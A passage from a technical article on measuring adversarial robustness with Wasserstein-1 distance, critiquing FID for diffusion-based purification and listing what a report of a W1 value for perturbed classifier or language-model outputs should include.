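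This result counts against FID more than against W1 bounds on outputs. To compute FID, one runs both collections of pictures through an image-recognition network, records a vector of features for each picture, and fits a Gaussian to each collection. FID is the squared $W_2$ distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mathbf{m}_1-\mathbf{m}_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

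where $\mathbf{m}_1, \mathbf{m}_2$ are the means and $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$ the covariance matrices. It ignores every difference that leaves these unchanged. For example, a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, so this formula gives zero, although W1 between the two is 0.54. Estimation adds further error. Yuezhang and Wei used 1,000 test pictures and 768 features, so each covariance matrix has about 295,000 separate entries.

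FID also compares whole collections instead of pairing each attacked picture with its clean version. If an attack turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the collection could stay the same while every label became wrong. An exact W1 between unlabelled collections has the same weakness. Both also compare the classifier's inputs rather than its outputs. A bound on the classifier's output distribution for each picture avoids both problems.

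Yuezhang and Wei did find a measure that correlates with robustness. They purified a clean picture and a slightly perturbed copy with the same random numbers, then divided the distance between the results by the size of the perturbation to get a compression rate. With noise removal alone, this rate fell from 0.461 to 0.177 as accuracy rose from 0.6% to 43.0%. The two procedures also had similar accuracies at similar rates, such as 35.3% at a rate of 0.201 and 34.9% at 0.195.

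The compression rate is closely related to W1, since under shared noise the average distance between the purified clean and purified perturbed pictures is an upper bound on W1 between their distributions. The relevant comparison is with the purified clean picture. The distance from the original clean picture grew during purification, from 1.08 to 3.64 on average in the usual procedure with 100 steps. But the published rates average over random perturbations, so they predict robustness but do not bound the effect of the worst attack.

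### What to report with a W1 value

"The largest W1 was 0.30" means little without further information. It would be a small shift on a severity scale from 0 to 10, but on the polar bear embeddings it would be almost as large as a complete reversal. A usable report of the same number might include the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Ground metric | Absolute difference between severity scores |
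| Scale | 0 to 10; clean scores are 2 (80%) and 3 (20%) |
| Perturbation set | 200 one-word synonym swaps, all tried |
| Sample size | 500 clean and 500 attacked answers, newly sampled for the worst edit |
| Baseline | 0.02 on average between two clean samples of 500 |

The estimated shift of 0.30 is far above the baseline, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. If each point costs \$1,000, the edit changes the average cost by at most about \$300. Producing a score of 9 or more requires moving a score up by at least 6 points, from 3 to 9, so the probability of such a score is at most about 0.30/6, or 5%. Both limits are approximate because 0.30 is an estimate, and they apply only to edits in the set.

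For embeddings, the scale should include distances for a few known paraphrases and reversals, because the maximum possible distance says little about meaning. Prompt length is also worth recording, because Rauba and colleagues found that longer contexts made shifts harder to detect. If W1 comes from a proof instead of samples, the report should give the proof's assumptions in place of the sample size and baseline.

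The description of the perturbation set should also state whether the attacker knows the model's random numbers. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests with 100 steps, the usual procedure was 71.9% accurate when the attacker did not know them and 23.7% accurate when the attacker did. An attacker who knows them can choose a different perturbation for each random draw, so a W1 measured for one fixed perturbation at a time does not cover this attack. The shared-noise bound covers it if the model's Lipschitz constant holds for every draw.
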